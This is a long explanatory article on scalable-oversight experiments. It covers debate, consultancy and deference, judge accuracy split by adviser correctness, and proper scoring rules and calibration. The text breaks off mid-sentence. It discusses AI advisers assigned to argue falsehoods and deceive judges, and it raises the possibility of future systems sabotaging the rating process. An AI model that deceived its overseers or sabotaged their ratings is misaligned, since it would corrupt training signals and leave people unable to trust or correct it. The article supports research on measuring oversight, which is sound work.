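# Outcome measures for human oversight experiments beyond judge accuracy

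## What is a human oversight experiment, and what does judge accuracy measure?

A human oversight experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Participants judge answers to questions they could not reliably settle alone. A better-informed AI system, or a human expert standing in for one, tries to persuade them, sometimes of something false. The researchers already know the correct answers, so they can count how often participants choose correctly.

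Researchers run human oversight experiments because of how developers train language models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. That works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) warned in *AI safety via debate* that some flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot tell true from false, training produces models that merely sound truthful. The term scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate when people can no longer judge outputs unaided.

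Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human, the human picks a winner, and training rewards the systems for winning. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Its theoretical support comes from complexity theory, with an idealised algorithm in place of the human, and Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suspected that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who follows arguments and checks facts might reach answers well beyond their own ability, while someone with a strong bias might reward the debater who plays to it. Only experiments on people could show which happens. AI systems in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell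 suggested having humans play every role.

The success of human oversight is hard to measure because oversight matters most where nobody knows the answer, so nobody can grade the judge's work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people do the task with the model's help, and experts grade the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with the labels of existing question sets, and later studies have mostly done the same.

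### How researchers create the knowledge gap

The simplest way to limit what a judge knows is to hide information. In a prototype that Irving and Askell describe, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and a single pixel that each debater may reveal at the end. The hidden material can also be a long story. A time limit has a similar effect. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes with stories of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

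Hiding a text from judges creates a clear knowledge gap, since hardly anyone can guess the plot of an obscure story, but the gap is artificial. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning and factual knowledge, not just in which pages they have seen. Experiments can come closer to that by using specialist subjects and stronger models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few lay people know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants recruited online judged arguments about these topics by Claude Opus 4.5, which had no documents that the judges lacked.

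This realism makes the gap between judge and AI harder to guarantee. In each of the two tasks that Bowman and colleagues ran, one of the five participants did so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the researchers excluded that person from the results. The kind of gap can also change the finding. When Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges, debate generally beat the judges' unaided answers on tasks where the text was hidden from the judges. When judges and debaters had the same material, debate gave a small advantage or none.

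The *judge* is the person, or in some studies the weaker model, who decides which answer is right. The *answer key* is the list of answers the researchers treat as correct. A *protocol* is the procedure for helping the judge. In *debate*, two better-informed parties argue for opposing answers. In *consultancy*, one better-informed party argues for a single answer, which in the usual design is right half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to support.

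### An early study with human debaters

Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancy comparison in an experiment at New York University from February to August 2023. In consultancy, one expert argues without an opponent and has a 50% chance of arguing for a falsehood. The researchers meant this as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback.

Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long texts, and were about science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. They kept only questions that most annotators had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all had got right with unlimited time. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters had read the story, which the judge never saw. Nineteen participants, twelve of them from the university's debate team, served as debaters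 and judges, and nobody judged two questions about the same story.

In each debate, the judge first read the question and gave a starting probability for each answer. In 91% of debates these probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so hiding the text evidently worked. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, after which judge and debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each debater's turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotes. These quotes were the only evidence the judge could be sure of. Irving and Askell had explained why a judge needs such evidence, using the example of two people who have seen a coin land and cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who has nothing to check. The software also held back each speech until both were in, because the dishonest debater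 often took longer to write. Consultancy followed the same pattern, but with the character limits doubled so that the judge could receive as much argument per round from one expert as from two.

The 413 sessions divided into four conditions, two with human experts and two with GPT-4 in their place.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
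| AI debate | 87 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The percentages fit 130 right verdicts out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy. The standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.043 for these counts, and one more mistake by a debate judge would have raised it to 0.059. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points. The design also had some imbalances, since the consultancy condition began only in June and the mix of participants changed over the months. Michael and colleagues checked part of this with a model that allows for differences in skill between judges, and the difference remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). It seems fair to treat the result as encouraging evidence for debate and to put little weight on the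 exact size of the gap.

The study's AI conditions are more dated than its human ones. GPT-4 quoted less than the human experts, often repeated quotes, and argued poorly for wrong answers. The study found no significant difference between AI debate and AI consultancy. A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar hidden-text experiment with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. The human debate team is also no longer the obvious stand-in for a strong AI debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters. Those experiments measured only persuasion, so they don't show whether a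 judge facing such systems would still find the truth.

### From a verdict to a percentage

Judge accuracy is the share of final verdicts that match the answer key. Suppose that the judge in session *i* ends by giving probability *pᵢ* to the answer that the key marks as correct. The verdict is then cut at 50%:

*cᵢ* = 1 if *pᵢ* > 0.5, and *cᵢ* = 0 if *pᵢ* < 0.5

Accuracy over *N* sessions is the mean of this right-or-wrong indicator:

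*A* = (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c_N*) / *N*

If four judges' final probabilities for the correct answer are 0.55, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.30, three are above 50%, so accuracy is 75%. Accuracy would still be 75% if the first judge had ended at 0.95, but it would fall to 50% if that judge had ended at 0.45. A judge who ends at exactly 50% has given no verdict, so researchers need a rule for that case. When judges pick an answer instead of giving a probability, researchers record *cᵢ* directly and there is no *pᵢ*.

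In consultancy, mean accuracy has to be taken over equal shares of sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy once with an honest consultant and once with a dishonest one, then averaged the two accuracies. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% in the honest half and 0% in the dishonest half, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

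All of this assumes that the answer key is correct. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each session whether the official answer was right. The debaters called 10% of questions totally ambiguous and thought the key was wrong on about 3% more. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that the highest realistic accuracy was about 92.5%, so a judge accuracy of 84% is closer to the maximum than it looks. Answer keys in harder subjects can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI systems on research problems in theoretical physics, found subtle errors in some of the experts' solutions, and once the experts had corrected them, the answers of OpenAI's Astra model turned out to be correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) accordingly separates model errors from cases in which the grader, the question or the reference solution was at fault.

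If errors in the answer key are unrelated to the judges' own errors, their effect on measured accuracy is easy to calculate. When each question has two possible answers, true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the key is wrong, measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. If 5% of the key is wrong, a protocol with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86% and one with 80% scores 77%, so a true difference of ten points shrinks to nine. Such random errors shrink differences between protocols but do not create them. Errors that match one protocol's typical mistakes would be more serious.

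### Why accuracy became the default

Accuracy has been an outcome measure since the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues. In that paper's small experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and the main result was that debate over six pixels raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Accuracy after the protocol is also the primary outcome of the newest large human experiment, by Carro and colleagues with 507 participants.

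Judge accuracy is appealing partly because it is simple. Anyone can understand "84% of verdicts were right", and calculating it doesn't require choosing a scoring formula. The judge only has to pick an answer, so researchers can measure accuracy for people with no practice in stating probabilities and for language models whose stated confidence may mean little.

Accuracy also has a natural baseline. With two answers, guessing gives 50% under any protocol, as Julian Michael stresses in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so a figure near 50% shows that the judge learned nothing usable. Other baselines also make sense. Khan and colleagues measured people who saw the questions without any help, and they scored 60%. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges began at 41.3%, below chance, because the researchers had deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the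 topic. After debate they reached 57.6% (p = 0.028), which was 16 points above their starting accuracy but less than eight points above chance.

Accuracy is convenient because it records each session only as right or wrong, but this leaves out four things. First, it ignores the judge's confidence, so a verdict at 51% counts the same as one at 99%, although Michael and colleagues had their judges' probabilities and scored them separately. Second, it doesn't record who persuaded the judge. A right verdict in consultancy may mean that an honest consultant convinced the judge or that a dishonest one failed to. Third, it doesn't separate sessions by whether the consultant was right. The 74% accuracy for human consultancy combines sessions with honest consultants and sessions with dishonest ones, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. Fourth, it weights easy and hard questions equally, so a protocol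 can owe its average to questions that needed little oversight.

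## When can accuracy rise without any better oversight?

Suppose a judge knows nothing about a subject and always adopts the answer of an adviser that is right on 75% of questions. The judge scores 75%. If a newer model that is right on 90% replaces the adviser, the judge scores 90%, still without checking anything. *Deference* means adopting an adviser's answer without testing it.

In the usual form of consultancy, the adviser's side is assigned at random, so deferring to the adviser doesn't improve a judge's accuracy. In the consultancy condition run by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 51% before the consultation and 49% after it. In ordinary use, an AI system gives the answer it rates most likely, which on many subjects is usually right. Open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own side, is closer to this, and deferring to the adviser there does improve accuracy.

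In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe an extreme case, a thought experiment called OpenTrust. The AI is free to choose either answer, and the judge always gives the chosen answer a probability of 100%. They argue that because current models mostly choose true answers, OpenTrust would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong AI, although it amounts to no oversight at all. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

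Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They propose agent score difference instead, on which OpenTrust would score zero. The OpenTrust example doesn't quite require that conclusion. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish checking from deference, but researchers can learn much more from the same verdicts if they separate the questions the adviser got right from those it got wrong.

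### Splitting accuracy by whether the adviser is right

Let *r* be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, *R* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *W* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

*A* = *r* × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *W*

A judge who always defers has *R* = 100% and *W* = 0%, so *A* equals *r*. If a judge defers only some of the time, with *R* at 90% and *W* at 40%, raising *r* by ten points raises *A* by five, even if the judge behaves the same way. Any judge who is more accurate when the adviser is right than when the adviser is wrong will appear to improve as the adviser becomes more accurate.

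Two protocols can also have the same overall accuracy but produce quite different errors. For example, an adviser might answer 300 of 400 questions correctly. In one protocol, the judge consults only the adviser, while in the other, a critic also comments on the adviser's answer.

| Protocol | Right verdicts when adviser is right | Right verdicts when adviser is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
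| Adviser only | 288 of 300 (96%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 75% |
| Adviser and critic | 252 of 300 (84%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 75% |

With the critic, judges catch 48 of the adviser's errors and wrongly reject 48 of its correct answers. Without the critic, they catch 12 and wrongly reject 12. Judge accuracy therefore matches the adviser's 75% under both protocols, but judges let through 52 wrong answers with the critic and 88 without it.

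If judges keep behaving the same way and the adviser's accuracy rises to 95%, judge accuracy reaches 91.8% in the adviser-only protocol and 82.2% in the protocol with the critic. With an adviser who is right half the time, the order reverses, at 54% and 66%. The ranking of the two protocols therefore depends on the adviser's accuracy. A better adviser is also harder for judges to beat, because there are more correct answers to reject by mistake for every error to catch. There are three when the adviser is 75% accurate and nineteen at 95%.

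High accuracy on the adviser's errors doesn't prove that judges are checking, either. On two-choice questions, a judge who ignores the adviser and tosses a coin is right on half of the questions the adviser gets wrong, but also on only half of the others. For any mixture of deferring and coin-tossing, *R* and *W* add up to 100%. In the example they add up to 108% without the critic and 132% with it, so the judges in both protocols have some information, whether from checking or from what they already knew.

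### Equal scores with different errors

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, with language models as judges. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given by itself and an opponent argues for the alternative. They selected existing sessions in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images.

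On questions with nothing hidden from the judge, including those with images, Kenton and colleagues' strongest judge was about equally accurate under open debate and open consultancy. On questions with hidden text, open consultancy led to higher accuracy. But judges were much more accurate in open debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, though somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one. Someone who saw only overall accuracy would miss this benefit and conclude that an opponent added nothing or did harm. They warned that training on verdicts from open consultancy could amplify the adviser's mistakes.

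Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did worse against advisers who had chosen a wrong answer than against advisers assigned one. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average. A low *W* may therefore partly reflect hard questions, so comparing *W* between two protocols on the same questions is safer than comparing *W* with *R* within one protocol.

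People show the same pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The analysis focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when it was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, which largely cancelled the gain and left no significant improvement overall. Other raters saw only the search results and quoted evidence. They scored 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for raters without help.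 This was the only version that significantly raised overall accuracy, perhaps because it gave raters evidence without a conclusion to adopt. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped.

Accuracy can stay steady even when judges largely stop checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges decide whether another model's solutions to programming and logic tasks were correct. They used macro-F1 instead of accuracy because accuracy favours judges who default to one verdict. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

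Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had verified the solution or merely summarised what others wrote about it. For the judge gpt-oss-20B, 67–82% of correct verdicts involved verification in two versions of open consultancy, compared with 16–31% in two versions of debate with a critic. Macro-F1 rose only 1.4 points from consultancy to full debate (p = 0.23), so even this better measure would not have shown the change.

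### A second look at an optimistic result

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues made simple oversight look promising. People who chatted with an unreliable model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did unaided. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies contributed to the improvement.

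Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* (2025 preprint, 2026 conference paper). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, participants who ended with the right answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong answer (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't consulted the model at all. Bowman's group had also run a replication with a stronger model, which showed a wider gap of 3.6 turns against 5.8.

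Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. Suppose, for example, that a person knows the answer to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses on the others, which gives 55% unaided. The model is right 70% of the time on both the questions the person knows and the rest. By answering the known questions and deferring on the others, the person scores 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, well above either alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the next model also knows everything the person knows, but is no better on the remaining questions. It scores 82% by itself, so the person no longer adds anything.

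The evidence for this strategy is only suggestive because nobody assigned participants to short or long conversations. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't fit the other task, the QuALITY questions about long stories. Right and wrong answers on that task followed conversations of almost identical length (4.53 and 4.54 turns), and participants didn't have time to read the whole story, so they couldn't know many of the answers. The reanalysis weakens the MMLU result as evidence that people can evaluate a model's claims, but has little effect on the QuALITY result.

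### Two experiments with a mostly reliable adviser

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people from the online panel Prolific to see what people do when they know little about a subject. Each person was given four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and arranged for it to be right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants also read an argument from the model for each answer before the conversation.

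Participants began at 55% accuracy. After the conversation, those who had seen no opposing arguments reached 69%, significantly below the model's own 75% (p = 0.003). Those who had seen the arguments reached 73%, which did not differ significantly from the model's score (p = 0.37). The planned test of whether the arguments increased the improvement in accuracy found no significant effect (p = 0.43), so the first two p-values don't show that the arguments helped overall. The group without the arguments also had the better Brier score, a measure of stated probabilities that the next section explains.

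When the model was wrong, however, participants who had seen the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not specified this analysis in advance, and each participant answered only one question where the model was wrong. The result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment designed for that purpose. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a benefit, because even a 16-point gain when the model was wrong would raise the total by only four points if the arguments made no difference when it was right.

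The split also explains why people did worse than the model they were consulting. Across both groups, participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model had been wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model had been right. They therefore rejected roughly 103 of its correct answers, more than the 72 errors they corrected.

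Even those 72 corrections overstate how much people checked. When Recchia and colleagues read the conversations, they found that in 20 cases the model had changed its position and argued for the right answer. In four others, the participant had apparently clicked the opposite of what they meant. Participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information in only 40 cases.

In the main experiment, which gave people better conditions, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received research guidance from GPT-4, which was a list of questions to investigate when checking its answer.

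The group with guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74% (p = 0.19). Scores varied so little between people that a hidden benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely. The groups also did not differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The guidance may have been poor. Experts reviewed the lists for those questions and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

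Scores of 73% and 74% with an adviser who is right 75% of the time suggest deference but don't prove it. Recchia and colleagues also tested ten people who answered the questions by searching the web, with no AI answer to defer to, and who also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer was useless or harmful.

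In the conference paper, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as adviser. Their own version of open consultancy was relatively easy to beat. Fabien Roger, who proposed the method in 2024, wanted the adviser to be a model trained with rewards for convincing the judge.

### Is deference a mistake?

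Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, and patients who overruled a good doctor on a hunch would usually do worse. The participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues would have scored four points higher if they had always accepted the model's answer. Checking also takes effort, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research that explains much over-reliance on AI as a reasonable trade-off between that effort and its likely benefit.

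Choosing when to defer can work better still. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and used the majority vote of human raters for the rest. This method was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy was 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. If the aim is to get as many right answers as possible from an adviser with a known record on similar questions, deference is a good policy and accuracy is a fair way to score it.

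The defence fails when nobody knows the AI's record. Researchers needed an answer key to know that GPT-4 was right on 75% of their questions. A good record on law and medicine is also weak evidence that a system is telling the truth about itself. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing an AI's claim to be aligned with human values who already leans towards believing it because the system is so competent elsewhere. Jain and colleagues add that future systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process, which would make past accuracy a poor guide to the answers that matter.

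Deference fails more completely when the verdict is a training signal. A judge who approves everything rewards true and false answers equally, so training does not favour the true ones. With a partly deferential judge, the two kinds of error also do unequal harm. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, whereas approving a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. By that standard, the protocol with the critic in the worked example is clearly better despite the tie, since it rewards 52 wrong answers instead of 88. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate reduced approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with open consultancy in three of five model pairings, with little change in how often judges rejected correct ones. In the other two, debate did not improve macro-F1.

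A very accurate adviser makes few errors, and human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can therefore take more effort, and that a lower error rate may not mean less harm if the volume of output grows. If AI triples the number of applications an agency must review while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

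## How should a judge's confidence be scored?

When judges state probabilities, researchers can score those as well as the verdicts. However, different scoring formulas measure different things and can rank the same judges in opposite orders.

Suppose two judges each decide 100 two-choice questions and get 75 right. Judge A assigns 80% probability to the chosen answer when right and 60% when wrong. Judge B assigns 95% every time. A is too cautious when right but, unlike B, is less confident when wrong. The example is artificial, since no real judge is wrong every time they say 60%, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

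| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Coin flip, always 50% | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 75% | 75% | 50% | Tie |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.2275 | 0.25 | A |
| Log score in bits (higher is better) | −0.57 | −1.14 | −1 | A |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | B |
| Mean log-odds (higher is better) | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0 | B |

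### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* is the average of (1 − *pᵢ*)², where *pᵢ* is again the judge's final probability for the correct answer. It is 0 for a judge who is always certain and right, and 0.25 for one who always says 50%. Judge A gives the correct answer 80% on 75 questions, and each of these adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total. On the other 25, A puts 60% on the wrong answer and 40% on the correct one, so each adds (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. A's score is therefore 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.12. Judge B gives the correct answer 95% on 75 questions and 5% on the other 25, for a score of 0.75 × 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.9025 = 0.2275.

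The *log score* is the average of log₂ *pᵢ*, measured in bits. A judge who is certain of the correct answer scores 0, one who gives it 50% scores −1, and one who gives it less scores lower. Judge A gets 0.75 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.57, and Judge B gets 0.75 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.05 = −1.14.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that judges get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a judge believes an answer is correct with probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

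*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected log score is

*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression in *p* is proportional to (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the maximum is again at *p* = *q*. A judge who reports a probability higher or lower than *q* therefore scores worse on average.

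The log score penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 99% adds 0.08 to the Brier penalty, which can never exceed 1. The same change lowers the log score by 2.3 bits, and the log score has no lower limit. This is why Judge B beats a coin flip on the Brier score but not on the log score. A judge who is right 75% of the time and always states the same confidence beats the coin flip on the Brier score at any confidence between 50% and 100%. On the log score, that judge loses the advantage once the stated confidence reaches about 92%.

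Neither result is a mistake, and the choice depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hesitant one. A heavy penalty for confident errors seems reasonable if an AI system might be trying to mislead its judge, but it also lets a few sessions dominate the average. In a sample of 96 sessions, one wrong verdict at 99% confidence lowers the mean log score by about 0.07 bits.

### Why mean log-odds rewards exaggeration

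Some studies instead average the *log-odds* of the correct answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Log-odds suit regression models because they have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 95% becomes 2.94. Probabilities below 50% become negative, so 20% becomes −1.39. Judge A's average is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.94, and Judge B's is 0.75 × 2.94 − 0.25 × 2.94 = 1.47. B scores much higher, although B's confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts are right.

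The reason is that mean log-odds is not proper. If a judge believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected value is

*q* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) = (2*q* − 1) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The judge's true belief, *q*, appears only in the multiplier. Whenever *q* is above 50%, the multiplier is positive, so the expected score keeps rising as the report approaches 100%. A judge whose true belief is 75% has an expected score of 0.55 for honestly reporting 75%, 1.47 for reporting 95% and 2.30 for reporting 99%.

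Even if participants don't know the scoring formula, one group may have higher mean log-odds than another because its verdicts are better or because its members state more extreme probabilities. A researcher can't tell which from the average alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten percentage points wide, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

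ECE = Σ (*n_k* / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *k* − mean confidence in bin *k*|

Judge A is right on all 75 verdicts given at 80% confidence, a gap of 0.20, and wrong on all 25 given at 60%, a gap of 0.60. The average gap, weighted by number of verdicts, is 0.30. Judge B has a single bin with a gap of 0.20.

ECE is useful for describing over- and underconfidence but is a poor overall score. Judge A could reduce it from 0.30 to zero by saying 75% every time, but A's confidence would then no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.12 to 0.1875. Someone who flips a coin and says 50% is also perfectly calibrated. Errors can also cancel within a bin, for instance when judges are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

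What ECE leaves out is *discrimination*, how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The Brier score includes both qualities, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the verdicts by stated confidence. Let *f_k* be the confidence in group *k*, *a_k* the accuracy in that group, and *m* the judge's overall accuracy. Then

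Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

where

miscalibration = Σ (*n_k* / *N*)(*f_k* − *a_k*)²

discrimination = Σ (*n_k* / *N*)(*a_k* − *m*)²

base uncertainty = *m*(1 − *m*)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of the split using three Brier scores. The original score uses the judge's stated confidences. The recalibrated score replaces each stated confidence with the judge's actual accuracy at that confidence. The base-rate score replaces them all with the judge's overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, discrimination is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and base uncertainty is the base-rate score itself.

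Recalibrating Judge A turns 80% into 100% and 60% into 0%, which gives a perfect score of 0. Recalibrating Judge B turns 95% into 75%, which gives a score of 0.1875. The base-rate score is 0.1875 for both.

| Part of the Brier score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Minus discrimination | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Plus base uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.2275 |

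B is better calibrated, but A has the better Brier score because A's discrimination more than makes up for the poor calibration. The log score also splits into calibration and discrimination components, and Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score does.

The split comes from weather forecasting, where base uncertainty depends on how often it rains and is the same for all forecasters. In oversight experiments, the event being forecast is "the judge's verdict is right", so base uncertainty depends on the judge, and is 0.134 at 84% accuracy and 0.192 at 74%. A study that compared two protocols only on miscalibration and discrimination would therefore leave out accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order of the answers on the screen and scoring the probability the judge gives to the first one. The Brier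 score stays the same, and base uncertainty becomes 0.25 for every judge. Accuracy then counts as part of discrimination, which becomes 0.25 for Judge A and 0.0625 for Judge B.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix calibration afterwards but can't improve discrimination. Someone who knew Judge A's record could read "80%" as near certainty and reverse every verdict given at 60%. But no correction of Judge B's constant 95% would reveal which quarter of the verdicts were wrong. In oversight, though, the correction has to be worked out from questions with known answers. It may fail on questions nobody can check, or against an adviser who has become better at misleading.

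### Measuring discrimination directly

The simplest direct measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong verdict from the same judge, with ties counting as half. Judge A has an AUC of 1 and Judge B has 0.5, the value for uninformative confidence. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so consistent exaggeration doesn't lower it.

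The number of wrong verdicts limits the precision of the AUC. Michael and colleagues' human debates produced about 130 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones. With those numbers, a measured AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.81, which is too wide to distinguish most protocols. Pooling judges can also inflate the AUC. If more accurate judges tend to state higher confidence, the pooled AUC can be high even when no individual judge can tell their own right verdicts from their wrong ones.

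Psychologists who study self-knowledge use a more elaborate measure, *meta-d′*. In signal detection theory, *d′* describes how well someone distinguishes two kinds of stimulus, such as true and false answers. Meta-d′ is the *d′* an ideal observer would need to produce a real person's pattern of confidence. If the two are equal, the person's confidence reports reflect all the information behind their verdicts, and if meta-d′ is lower, the reports leave some of it out. Researchers can use the ratio of meta-d′ to *d′* to compare people of different ability. AUC is less suited to this because confidence is generally more informative when the task is easy.

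Estimating meta-d′ for one person takes many judgments, ideally a hundred or more, with a reasonable number of errors at each confidence level. The four questions per person in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment are far too few, and even the 48 in their main experiment are not many. Statistical models that pool data across participants can help, but they estimate a group's average better than an individual judge's score. With little data, a judge can get an extreme score by chance. For example, a judge with only two wrong verdicts, both at low confidence, looks as perfect as Judge A.

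### The scores in an early debate study

Michael and colleagues built a proper scoring rule into their experiment. The judge's score was

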